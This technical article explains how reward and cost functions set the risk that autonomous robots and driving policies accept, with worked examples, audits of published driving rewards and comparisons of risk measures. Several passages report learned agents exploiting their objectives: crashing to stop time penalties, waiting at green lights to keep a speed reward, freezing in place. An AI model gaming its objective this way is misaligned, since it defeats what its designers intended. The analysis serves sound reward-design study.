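# Efficiency and Caution in Autonomous Systems: How Objectives Encode Risk Preferences

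## What an objective is and how it makes a system fast or careful

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions for a period without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, Mars rovers and satellites that steer around debris. Many of these systems rank their options with an *objective*, a function that scores outcomes by adding points for progress and subtracting them for delays or crashes. Whoever sets those values also decides, often without noticing, how much danger the system will accept to save time.

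### The parts of an objective

For a robot that carries parts across a building site, the *state* is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, how much charge it has left and whether a forklift is coming. An *action* is something it can do in that state, such as driving on, turning or waiting. Its *policy* is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state. A fixed list of moves would not be enough, because wheels slip and forklifts turn up, and the robot needs an action for whatever state it ends up in.

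The objective assigns a number after each action. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy by trial and error, that number is a *reward*, and the system maximises the total. Engineers in planning and control usually use a *cost* instead, which the system minimises. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats the two as equivalent, since multiplying by −1 turns one into the other.

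A policy can produce many possible totals, because the same rule can get the robot across on one trip and into a trench on another. The standard score for a policy is therefore its *expected total*, the average of the possible totals weighted by their probabilities. If a trip produces costs c₁ to c_T, its total is G = c₁ + … + c_T, and the policy's score is J = E[G]. A system that ranks policies by J alone is *risk-neutral*, meaning that a disaster affects the ranking only through what it adds to the average. Majumdar and Pavone, in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that a passenger would be satisfied to learn that the car does not crash on average.

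Many objectives also contain a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward or penalty k steps ahead by γᵏ. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, justifies discounting on the grounds that people prefer to get the same reward sooner and that the next step may never come, so γ = 0.9 can represent a 10% chance that it doesn't. Discounting has a drawback for a machine that can break things, because at γ = 0.99 per minute, damage that appears three hours from now counts for about a sixth as much as immediate damage. Knox and colleagues note that the generally accepted practice for tasks with a definite end, such as a single drive, is not to discount. Nearly all the driving papers they reviewed discount anyway, because it helps the learning algorithms.

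A system usually hurries because its objective includes a *time cost*, a penalty for each unit of time or delay. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot in a maze that receives −1 for every step until it escapes. The chapter also includes a puzzle about a robot that gets +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, and that never seems to improve. Without discounting, an escape after a week earns the same +1 as an escape after a minute, so the designer has left the desired speed out of the objective.

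### Two routes across the site

Suppose the robot has to reach the far side of the site and has two ways to get there. The fast route takes 10 minutes and carries a 1% chance of losing the robot. The slow route takes 30 minutes and carries a 0.1% chance. Charge 1 per minute and L for a loss, and assume for simplicity that the robot pays for the whole trip time either way. L is the *failure penalty*, here in units of minutes. The expected costs are:

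- fast route: 10 + 0.01 × L
- slow route: 30 + 0.001 × L

The two averages are equal when 0.009 × L = 20, or L is about 2,222. The fast route has the lower average below that value, and the slow route does above it. When L is 1,000, the fast route averages 20 and the slow route 31. When L is 5,000, the fast route averages 60 and the slow route 35.

The same risk-neutral robot can be reckless or careful depending on the size of the penalty, and the right size is not easy to guess. With a penalty of 1,000 and a charge of 1 per minute, the robot takes a route that will destroy about one machine in every hundred crossings, even though the penalty looks large next to the charge. The break-even penalty equals the charge for roughly 37 hours of the robot's time.

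Only the ratio between the failure penalty and the time cost matters. If a rush order doubles the charge per minute, the break-even penalty also doubles, to about 4,444. A robot with L at 3,000 then switches from the slow route to the fast one, even though its failure penalty is unchanged. Discounting at γ = 0.99 per minute, with any loss falling at the end of the trip, lowers the threshold to a little under 2,000.

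Gao gives an example with more than two options, in which a robot moves on a grid of three rows and four columns. One exit is worth +1 and another is worth −1. Each move goes as intended 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise, 10% to each side. Gao varies only the penalty per step.

| Charge per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 1.6284 | From most squares, head for the nearest exit, even the −1 exit |
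| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Take the shortest way to +1 and accept some risk of slipping into −1 |
| 0.04 | Take the long way round, with a little risk left |
| 0 to 0.0221 | Take no risk at all, however long that takes |
| Below 0 (each step earns a reward) | Never leave |

In the square between the −1 exit and a wall, the robot's optimal action depends on the penalty per move. At a penalty of 0.04, it drives straight past the exit, with a 10% chance of slipping into it. Below 0.0221, it drives into the wall repeatedly until it slips sideways out of the square, which takes five attempts on average.

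In the top row of the table, the robot seeks out the bad exit just to stop the per-step penalties. Something similar may explain a result in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), which studies a robot arm that reaches past pillars and receives a constant penalty per step. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the attempt, and the policy without the added safety term collapsed to a 100% collision rate during training. The paper treats this as a failure to learn, but a crash that also stops the penalties would push the policy toward collisions too.

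Published objectives often contain such exchange rates. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) gives a simulated pedestrian a reward of 40 − 0.5t for reaching the far pavement at time t, and −40 for a collision with the car. Ignoring the smaller terms, arriving at t = 160 scores the same as being hit. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties and speed terms among the most frequently used rewards.

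There is decent evidence, at least in simulation, that learned drivers respond to the size of the penalties in their objectives. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and gave each car a random collision penalty coefficient between 0 and 1. Pairs in which both cars had coefficients below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions. At least one such car was involved in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% expected by chance. The penalty for hitting the road border had a more limited effect. Cars with very low coefficients for this penalty left the road more often, but raising the coefficient above about 0.25 made no further difference.

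Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, used the same technique to get cautious and aggressive drivers out of a single policy, then fixed the coefficients at a "careful-driver" setting for use. In that setting, the penalty for a collision is 3.0 plus a supplement for speed, and the reward for driving along the lane is 0.0025 per second. The 3.0 alone cancels the reward from 20 minutes of driving. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) controls how aggressive or timid the driver is in a racing game with two weights, one on collisions and one on overtaking.

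### Three sources of caution

In the building site example with L at 1,000, the robot takes the fast route because its cost is 20, against 31 for the slow route. If the robot starts taking the slow route, at least three things could explain the change.

Someone may have raised the failure penalty to 3,000 because they thought the old figure was too low for the loss of a robot. The fast route now scores 40 and the slow one 33, where lower is better.

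Alternatively, someone could leave the penalty at 1,000 and make the robot *risk-averse*, which means giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. If a loss gets three times its normal weight, the 1% counts as 3% and the 0.1% as 0.3%, so the costs are again 40 and 33.

The robot's estimate of the danger can also rise while the penalty and the weighting stay the same. If it has rained, for example, the robot might now put the chances of loss at 3% and 0.3%, which again gives costs of 40 and 33.

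An observer could not tell the three apart from this one choice, but they behave differently when the circumstances change. If a surveyor establishes that the fast route carries a 1% risk, and each robot accepts that figure, the one with the inflated estimate returns to the fast route and the other two do not. Those two differ when a robot is certain to be lost unless its owner spends 2,000 minutes on a rescue. A penalty of 3,000 justifies the rescue, but a penalty of 1,000 with triple weighting does not, because a certain loss already has full weight and the weighting cannot increase it.

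Philosophers draw a version of the same distinction. In the orthodox theory of rational choice, an act's value is the average of its outcomes' utilities (how good each outcome is), weighted by their probabilities. Buchak, in a précis of the book *Risk and Rationality*, argues for a third component, the decision-maker's attitude to risk. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that the weight on an outcome then depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better. According to a review of *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Buchak proves that preferences over enough different acts, if they meet certain constraints, determine a unique probability function and a unique risk function along with the utilities. So in principle, separating a decision-maker's attitude to risk from their utilities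 takes a long enough record of choices rather than a single one.

A bigger penalty can replace the weighting in a single choice between two routes, as the identical sums above show, but Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this fails in general. They compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person might well prefer the 5. Economists usually model such a preference with a concave utility function, under which each extra unit of reward is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that no ordinary reward, given at each step according to the current state and action, ranks all policies the way such a function does. Intuitively, the worth of the next unit depends on how much reward has already come in, which a per-step reward does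 not track.

If the designer only wants one particular policy to rank highest, and that policy is a fixed rule from states to actions, some per-step reward will always achieve this. Skalse and Abate think this is of limited use, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in complex environments, so the objective must also rank the less good policies correctly. Majumdar and Pavone object that shaping the costs to produce caution can quickly turn into "cost function hacking". They would rather have the costs reflect the actual costs of outcomes and put the caution into a separate risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of possible costs into one number.

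Keeping the failure penalty, the probabilities and the weight on losses separate also helps prevent counting the same concern several times. Suppose one team triples the failure penalty to be safe, another triples the estimated probabilities, and a third triples the weight on losses. Each change looks modest, but together they multiply the effect of a possible failure by 27. The fast route's total rises to 280, and the robot would choose the slow route even if it took more than four hours.

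### Why caution is not the same as safety

Careful options can also reduce how much work a system does. The textbook chapter describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office. When its battery is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. Searching finds the most cans but may drain the battery, in which case the robot must be rescued and receives a penalty of 3. Waiting brings in fewer cans, and recharging brings in none. Without the penalty, the robot would never have a reason to recharge, since the rescue also leaves it with a full battery. If the penalty is large enough, the robot never searches on a low battery.

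In driving, the extreme case of caution is a car that does not move. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) warns that giving too little weight to the desired speed produces a vehicle that crawls or stands still. Knox and colleagues note that a heavy collision penalty can also lead a learning algorithm to keep the car parked, because its current policy is in fact not safe enough for driving, and the policy then never improves. Planning for the worst case has the same result. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage".

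A car that stops in traffic is a bigger problem than a parked car, because it is in the way and other drivers do not expect it there. When Sisask and colleagues tested their cars with every penalty at its maximum, the cars got stuck in 17% of the scenarios on one set of benchmark routes. In one pattern, the car pulled out to pass another vehicle and met oncoming traffic. Both drivers braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the road. In another, the car stopped halfway through a tight turn although it had room to finish. This second pattern may have little to do with caution, since the researchers suspect that such turns were unfamiliar from training.

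Penalties on manoeuvres can also backfire. Knox and colleagues describe a published reward function with a penalty for changing lanes, presumably because steady driving tends to be safer. The penalty also discourages the car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian or driver more room.

The building site example also has a hidden assumption of this kind, that all the danger comes from the routes themselves. Simply being on the site could also carry some risk each minute, for example from falling loads or passing trucks. The slow route would expose the robot to that risk for 20 extra minutes, and its safety advantage is only 0.9 percentage points. If the background risk is above 0.045% per minute, or about 1 in 2,222, the slow route is the more dangerous of the two, and raising L strengthens the case for the fast one.

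## Work out what risks the present objective accepts

Knox and colleagues give a way to calculate how much risk an objective accepts without a simulator or a trained policy. They designed it for cars, but it works for any machine that can safely do nothing.

### Score three runs

The calculation has four steps.

1. Add up the objective over three imagined runs. In one the car stays parked (G_idle), in another it reaches its destination (G_success), and in the third it drives well until it crashes halfway (G_crash).
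2. Check that the crash scores lower than staying parked. If it doesn't, the objective favours setting off even when a crash is certain, and there is nothing more to calculate.
3. Otherwise, find the crash probability q at which setting off and staying parked have the same average score. This is the *indifference point*, q = (G_success − G_idle) / (G_success − G_crash).
4. Convert q to kilometres per collision with the formula ((1 − q)/q + 0.5) × trip length. The fraction (1 − q)/q is the number of completed trips for each crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip that ends in one.

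Suppose a car earns 1 point per km on a 10 km trip and loses P points if it crashes. Staying parked scores 0, completing the trip scores 10 and crashing halfway scores 5 − P. If P is 100, a crash scores −95, and driving has the same expected score as staying parked when the crash probability q is 10/105, or about 9.5%. At that probability, the car completes an average of 9.5 trips for each crash. It therefore drives 95 km on completed trips and 5 km on the trip that ends in a crash, or 100 km per collision.

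For any P above 5, the formula gives P kilometres, so this objective favours driving once crashes are rarer than one per P km. Trip length does not change this threshold, but it does change the probability per trip (at P = 100, a 1 km trip has an indifference point of about 1%). The objective does not determine whether one crash per 100 km is tolerable, so the acceptable rate has to come from somewhere else.

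### What the older driving rewards accepted

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and could calculate scores for nine. In seven of those nine, the reward function gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to staying parked.

The table shows two of those seven and the two that passed. CARLA is a widely used driving simulator whose original paper included a reward function. CIRL combined imitation of human drivers with reinforcement learning. The intersection paper dealt with crossings where the car's view is blocked, and LeTS-Drive dealt with driving through crowds.

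| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Favours driving once crashes are rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | No limit |
| CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | No limit |
| Intersections (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | One per 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | One per 1.02 km |

(For LeTS-Drive, the published calculation prints the crash score as −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The result of 1.02 km follows from the full penalty, and so from a score of about −2,342.)

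CIRL shows that a penalty can look large but have very little effect. Its reward function subtracted 100 for hitting a vehicle, but it also added the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second. Driving at 60 km/h therefore offset the penalty in about a sixth of a second.

By a rough estimate, drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States drive about 2,000 km per collision. All nine rewards accept more frequent crashes than that. The strictest, LeTS-Drive, accepts a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often. In the 10 km example, P would have to be about 2,000 to require driving as safe as the drunk teenagers'.

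These figures are approximate because Knox and colleagues had to assume some route lengths and speeds, and the human crash rates count only collisions reported to the police. One of the nine papers was also about a racing game, to which they agree real-world standards do not apply. But no plausible correction to the assumptions would close a 2,000-fold gap. It is more likely that the accepted risk was a by-product of getting the learner to work. All eight research groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove well enough.

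### Rewards from 2025 and 2026

Ways to check a reward have improved, but several recent rewards would still do badly in the test. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) rewards the car for the percentage of its route that it completes and subtracts 1 for a collision. A crash halfway through the route scores about 49 and staying parked scores 0, so this reward fails at step 2. The penalty is deliberately small, because a larger one would punish the learner for starting to drive at all.

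However, a collision also ends the run, so the car forfeits the half of the route it has not driven. It gets 51 fewer points than if it had finished, which is a good reason to avoid crashing. In simulation, the trained car scored 64 on a benchmark that combines route completion with penalties for infractions, while an earlier learned driver called Roach scored 22. Failing the test therefore means that the objective will still favour driving if crashes turn out to be hard to avoid, not that the trained car will crash all the time.

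*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a reward of 25 for arriving, a penalty of 10 for hitting another vehicle and a penalty of 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those terms alone, the indifference points are 71% for vehicles and 63% for pedestrians and cyclists. Rewards for progress raise them further. However, a system with a separate limit on risk may drive far more safely than its reward suggests. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and draws the collision weight at random between 0 and 3 during training. Ignoring a supplement for speed and some smaller terms, the indifference point is 25% at the strictest weight, 3.

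*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) passes step 2. It scores driving in 3.2-second stretches. A stretch with a collision gets −5, which replaces any score for progress, while a stretch in which the car stands in a safe spot gets about 0.

In some newer systems, such as Sisask and colleagues', the policy takes the penalty coefficients as inputs, so an operator can change the accepted risk after training. The test should then use the coefficients that the car will run with.

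*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) offers a better check by turning the comparison of runs into a score. A person ranks pairs of outcomes, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well those rankings match the objective's, from 1 for full agreement to −1 for complete disagreement. An outcome can be a gamble. In the paper's example, success scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, so a trip with a 10% chance of crashing averages 4 and ranks above staying parked. Someone who would refuse that trip would rank staying parked higher, which would lower the coefficient.

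To find out how much risk the objective accepts, a person needs to rank gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes. The guaranteed outcomes rank the same way, with success first, parking second and the crash last, whether a crash scores −1 or −1,000,000.

Some evidence suggests that the coefficient helps. In a study of 11 practitioners, they had a 41% higher success rate at picking rewards that trained good policies when they had the coefficient. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a second study, also with 11 people, who tuned eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. The landers touched down on the pad 63% of the time when trained on rewards from people who saw the coefficient, compared with 20% when trained on rewards from people who didn't. Each group had only five or six people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

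The second paper also learns the weights directly from rankings. For a timid racing driver, the method set the collision weight to 2.4, up from a default of 0.5, and the reward for overtaking to zero. The timid drivers collided less and finished further back. The three-run test applies to learned weights too, because they are also numbers in an objective.

### Settings that change the pace unnoticed

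The penalty and the reward for progress are the obvious settings to check, but several others can also make a system faster or more careful without anyone intending it.

A reward proportional to speed, given at every step, adds up to the distance covered. Over a fixed route, slow and fast drives get the same total because the slow drive collects smaller rewards for longer. If training runs last a fixed time instead, a faster car covers more distance and gets more reward. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards both distance and speed, so it rewards distance twice. If a speed reward adds another 1 per km to the 10 km example, an objective with a crash penalty of 100 accepts one crash per 50 km instead of one per 100 km.

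Roach, by contrast, had a reward for matching a desired speed. The desired speed at a red light was zero, so the car earned the full reward for standing still. When Jaeger and colleagues trained Roach, they found that the car sometimes learned to wait at a green light until it turned red again.

**Discounting.** At γ = 0.99 per step, a crash 200 steps ahead counts for 13% of its penalty. At ten steps a second, as in Jaeger and colleagues' work, 200 steps take only 20 seconds. The discount over a given time depends on the length of a step as well as γ. One of the older papers applied 0.99 every 0.4 seconds, which leaves 61% of the penalty for a crash 20 seconds ahead. The racing-game paper applied it every 33 milliseconds, which leaves about 0.2%. CIRL used 0.9 every tenth of a second, so a crash two seconds ahead counted for 12%.

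In the 10 km example at 36 km/h, the crash comes 5,000 steps after the start. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a crash penalty of 100 is worth essentially nothing when the car decides whether to set off, so setting off always scores higher. The car would still brake for a pedestrian in front of it, because the crash would then be close. But the objective gives it no reason to take early precautions, such as choosing a quieter road or staying at home in a storm.

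Discounting also reduces how much reward a car loses by crashing. Suppose a route under Jaeger and colleagues' reward takes 100 seconds at a steady pace. Halfway along, the car still has 50 points to earn, but discounting makes them worth about 10. If it crashed then, it would lose about 11 points, compared with 51 without discounting.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a steeper version that divides the collision penalty by the number of steps until the crash. A crash ten steps ahead gets a tenth of the penalty for a crash in the next step. The stated reason is that later crashes are less likely to happen in practice, so the penalty combines an estimate of how likely a crash is with a judgement of how bad it would be.

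**Limits on the reward.** To keep training stable, *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026) limits the total reward at each step to between −20 and 50. If a crash already brings the total to −20, raising the collision penalty has no effect.

A crash that ends the run also stops the time penalty, just as the −1 exit did for Gao's robot. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle that will not move. A human would wait, but the car's penalties for lack of progress keep adding up until they exceed the penalty for driving into the obstacle. The break-even wait is the collision penalty divided by the penalty per second. LeTS-Drive's penalties were 1 per second and about 500 for a very slow collision, so under that objective the car should wait a little over eight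 minutes and then hit the obstacle. Its runs stopped after two minutes, so the problem could not arise in training.

Time limits also affect the indifference point. Knox and colleagues scored a parked car in LeTS-Drive at −120 because it would incur the time penalty for 120 seconds. With a limit of 240 seconds, the parked car scores −240, and the accepted crash rate rises from one per 1.02 km to one per 0.42 km, even though the reward is unchanged. Abouelazm and colleagues don't penalise runs that end because they took too long, so that the car can wait a long time at a junction. Their full reward, which also penalises getting too close to other vehicles, cut collisions by 21% on average compared with baseline rewards. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* applies its time penalty only while the car is moving or accelerating, so the penalty creates no incentive for a parked car to set off.

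The rule for ending a run can also make a small change in a setting sharply increase what a car loses in a collision. In Sisask and colleagues' simulation, a collision ends the run only if the car's collision coefficient is 0.5 or more. At 10 m/s, a car with a coefficient of 0.49 receives a penalty of 0.98 and drives on, while a car at 0.50 receives a penalty of 1.00 and also loses every later waypoint, each worth 0.25.

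**Missing attributes.** If the objective omits an attribute, the system will sacrifice it for any gain in the attributes that are included. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists nine publications whose rewards ignore passengers' comfort, so those cars were not penalized for hard acceleration. It also points out that the simplest collision penalty is the same for a low-speed bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. A flat penalty gives a car no reason to brake once a crash is unavoidable. Automating reward design may not fill such gaps, at least in racing. The rewards generated in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) covered the same categories as the hand-made ones, namely progress, collisions, leaving the track and passing.

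**Hints.** Learning is slow when the only reward comes at the end of a drive, so designers often add hints, which are small rewards for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying in the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues found this practice, called *reward shaping*, in at least 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed. None of the eight they could examine closely separated the hints from the true objective or discussed whether the hints were safe. The racing-game researchers did notice that their hint kept the car in the middle of the track when a faster line was available.

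Potential-based shaping is a safe form. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), and each step from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a long run, the middle terms cancel, leaving only the starting state's number. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for runs that go on indefinitely, this doesn't change the ranking of all outcomes that share the same distribution of starting states. The accepted risk therefore stays the same.

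When runs end, the last state's number must also be zero. Suppose the hint in the 10 km example is the number of kilometres covered so far, without discounting. If the number drops back to zero when the run ends, the hint cancels out. If it doesn't, the hint adds 10 to the reward for a completed trip and 5 to the reward for a crash halfway. This doubles the reward per km, so the objective accepts twice as many crashes.

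### The learner that refuses to move

Suppose someone raises P to 2,000, to match the drunk teenager. A car that starts learning from scratch might crash every 2 km. For each kilometre, it would earn 1 and lose an average of 1,000 in penalties, so it stays parked and never improves. This is the main practical argument for small penalties.

Some cars that stay put are just following their objective. *DriveMind* (2025) compares its method with older rewards, including one that contains nothing except a penalty for collisions. The learners settled at speeds near zero, which is the best available policy when progress earns nothing. In other cases the learner gets stuck although driving would score higher. Jaeger and colleagues trained Roach with larger batches of data, and on many routes it stopped driving, because a stationary car still collected good marks for its position and direction. (Robots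 can also freeze because their predictions of other people are too uncertain, which is a separate problem.)

Knox and colleagues have two replies. The first is to begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier system whose reward penalized collisions and leaving the road but gave nothing for progress. It learned to drive anyway, partly because it was also trained to imitate human drivers, and partly because the surrounding traffic replayed recorded journeys and would run into a car that stood still. Jaeger and colleagues saw a similar benefit in a simulator that starts each run with the car already moving at a human driver's speed, so that it cannot avoid driving.

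The second reply is to start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value during training. In the 10 km example, driving beats parking only while P is below the number of kilometres the learner covers per crash, so a learner that crashes every 2 km needs a P below 2. When it reaches 50 km per crash, P can rise to nearly 50, and so on until P reaches 2,000. The low early penalties are a temporary form of shaping and don't change the final objective.

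Knox and colleagues list experiments on this as future work, so the schedule is sensible but untested. If the learner stops improving at 300 km per crash, raising P past 300 as scheduled will teach the car to stay parked. The team would have to keep P just under 300 to get a car that drives.

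## Choose a measure of risk

The indifference points in the last section hold for a risk-neutral system. To make a system risk-averse without changing its failure penalty, a designer can replace the average with another risk measure. The system then picks the plan that scores lowest on that measure.

The two routes across the building site show how much the choice of risk measure matters. With a failure penalty of 1,000 minutes, the fast route's total is 10 minutes on 99% of trips and 1,010 on the other 1%. The slow route's total is 30 minutes on 99.9% of trips and 1,030 on the other 0.1%. In the table, G is a trip's total in minutes, including any penalty.

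| Risk measure | Formula | Fast | Slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[G] | 20 | 31 | Fast |
| Mean plus variance, λ = 0.01 | E[G] + λ × Var[G] | 119 | 41 | Slow |
| Exponential utility, a = 0.002 | (1/a) × ln E[exp(aG)] | 41 | 33 | Slow |
| Value at risk at 95% | Smallest g for which P(G ≤ g) ≥ 0.95 | 10 | 30 | Fast |
| CVaR, β = 5% | Minimum over s of s + E[max(G − s, 0)] / β | 210 | 50 | Slow |
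| Worst case | Largest possible G | 1,010 | 1,030 | Fast |

### What each measure leaves out

Under expected cost, a plan that always costs exactly 20 ties with the fast route, although it never destroys a robot.

The mean-plus-variance measure penalizes spread by adding the variance, multiplied by a weight λ, to the mean cost. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the designer sets λ. The robot takes the slow route once λ exceeds about 0.0012. However, a trip that costs much less than average raises the variance just as one that costs much more does. Two plans with the same mean and variance also get the same score, even if the robot could be lost under only one of them.

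Exponential utility, also known as entropic risk, applies an exponential function to each possible cost, averages the results and takes a logarithm to convert back to minutes. Large costs dominate the average because the exponential grows steeply. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that the score equals the expected cost when the parameter is zero and approaches the worst case as the parameter grows.

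For small a, the score is close to the mean plus a/2 times the variance, and engineers usually interpret it that way. Smith and Chapman (2021) warn in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* that this approximation holds only under restricted conditions. At a = 0.002, it wrongly favours the fast route, giving it 30 and the slow route 32, when the true scores are 41 and 33. The variance does not capture how lopsided the costs are, with low costs on nearly every trip and extremely high costs on a few.

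*Value at risk* at 95% is the lowest cost that a trip stays within at least 95% of the time. A 1% chance of losing the robot is too rare to affect it. At 99.5%, the scores become 1,010 and 30, so a small change in the level makes a danger that had no effect determine the choice.

Value at risk also ignores the size of costs beyond its threshold. In *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017) give the example of an uninsured driver with a 7.5% chance of a $2,500 accident and a 0.5% chance of a $10,000 one. The value at risk at 95% is $2,500, and it would still be $2,500 if the larger accident cost $1 million.

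CVaR averages the worst fraction β of cases, so the size of a rare loss does affect it. In the insurance example, CVaR at 5% rises from $3,250 to $102,250. On the fast route, the worst 5% of trips are the 1% that end in a loss plus another 4% that cost the usual 10. Its CVaR at 5% is therefore (0.01 × 1,010 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = 210.

The formula in the table gives the same answer. It uses the best threshold s, which is the value at risk, here 10. The expected excess over this threshold is 10 (a 1% chance of 1,000). Dividing by 0.05 gives 200, and adding the threshold gives 210.

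CVaR, however, gives little or no weight to savings in the better cases. A plan that always costs 210 has the same CVaR as the fast route, even though its average cost is more than ten times as high. One remedy is to minimise a mix of the mean and CVaR, an option that *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) includes in its survey.

The worst-case measure ignores probabilities. The robot can be lost on either route, so their worst cases differ only by the 20 minutes of extra travel, and the robot takes the faster route.

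### Too much aversion can bring back the fast route

The more dangerous route scores better under the most pessimistic measure in the table, and also under CVaR if β is small enough.

| β | Fast | Slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the average) | 20 | 31 | Fast |
| 45% | 32 | 32 | Tie |
| 5% | 210 | 50 | Slow |
| 1% | 1,010 | 130 | Slow |
| 0.2% | 1,010 | 530 | Slow |
| 0.1% | 1,010 | 1,030 | Fast |

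For β of 1% or more, the fast route scores 10 + 10/β and the slow route 30 + 1/β, with β as a fraction. The two scores are equal at β = 0.45. As β falls below 1%, the fast route's score stops rising because every trip in its tail ends in a loss. The slow route's tail still contains ordinary trips that a smaller β removes, so its score keeps rising and passes the fast route's at β of about 0.102%. The slow route therefore has the better CVaR only for β between about 0.1% and 45%.

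Exponential utility also makes the robot take the slow route only within a range, when a is between about 0.0015 and 0.115. Below or above that range, the robot takes the fast route. A designer who increases the risk aversion after every near miss could eventually make the robot less careful.

The same extreme setting can also make the robot far too cautious if it has a safe alternative. Suppose a worker could carry the part instead, at a guaranteed cost of 1,000. Under the worst-case measure, the robot would choose the worker over either route. Under CVaR at 5%, it would do so only if the guaranteed cost were at most 50. To avoid the lower end of the window, a designer can keep β well above the failure probability of the safest available plan.

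### The case for coherent measures

One way to choose a risk measure is to list the properties a sensible one should have. Majumdar and Pavone do this for robots, with axioms that mostly come from finance. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. The size of the deposit is the risk measure, and it should satisfy six axioms.

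1. **Monotonicity.** If one plan costs no more than another whatever happens, it does not need a larger deposit.
2. **Translation invariance.** A certain extra cost of 5 adds 5 to the deposit.
3. **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
4. **Subadditivity.** Two robots together never need more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly.
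5. **Comonotone additivity.** If the two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
6. **Law invariance.** Plans with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit.

A measure that follows the first four rules is *coherent*. CVaR, expected cost and the worst case follow all six.

Mean plus variance breaks the first rule, which is the hardest to give up. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, controllers A and B face four equally likely disturbances. A's costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and B's are 2, 2, 3 and 4, so A is never worse. With λ = 1, A scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 and B scores 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375. The robot picks B because A's chance of a lower cost increases its variance. Mean-upper-semideviation avoids this by adding a penalty only for costs above the mean. Wang and Chapman list it as coherent for weights between 0 and 1.

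Mean plus variance also breaks the third rule, and this can cause trouble in ordinary engineering work. At λ = 0.001, it scores the two routes at 30 and 32, and the robot goes fast. If a programmer changes the units from minutes to seconds but leaves λ alone, the scores become 36,840 and 5,456, and the robot goes slow. Exponential utility can flip in the same way. (Majumdar and Pavone say that mean plus variance fails the second rule too, but a certain extra cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged, so it passes.)

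Value at risk breaks only the fourth rule. Suppose a route costs 10 and has a 4% chance of an additional loss of 1,000. One robot's value at risk at 95% is 10. If two robots use the route with independent risks, the chance of at least one loss is 7.8%, so their joint value at risk is 1,020, but their separate deposits total only 20. CVaR at 5% is 810 for one robot and 1,052 for the pair, so pooling the risk reduces the total deposit. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

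The axioms are more useful for ruling out measures than for choosing one. Expected cost and the worst case satisfy all six, and the robot takes the fast route under either one. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that any measure satisfying the six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of β, so the designer still has to choose the weights. For example, putting half the weight on β = 100% and half on β = 5% gives the routes scores of 115 and 40.5.

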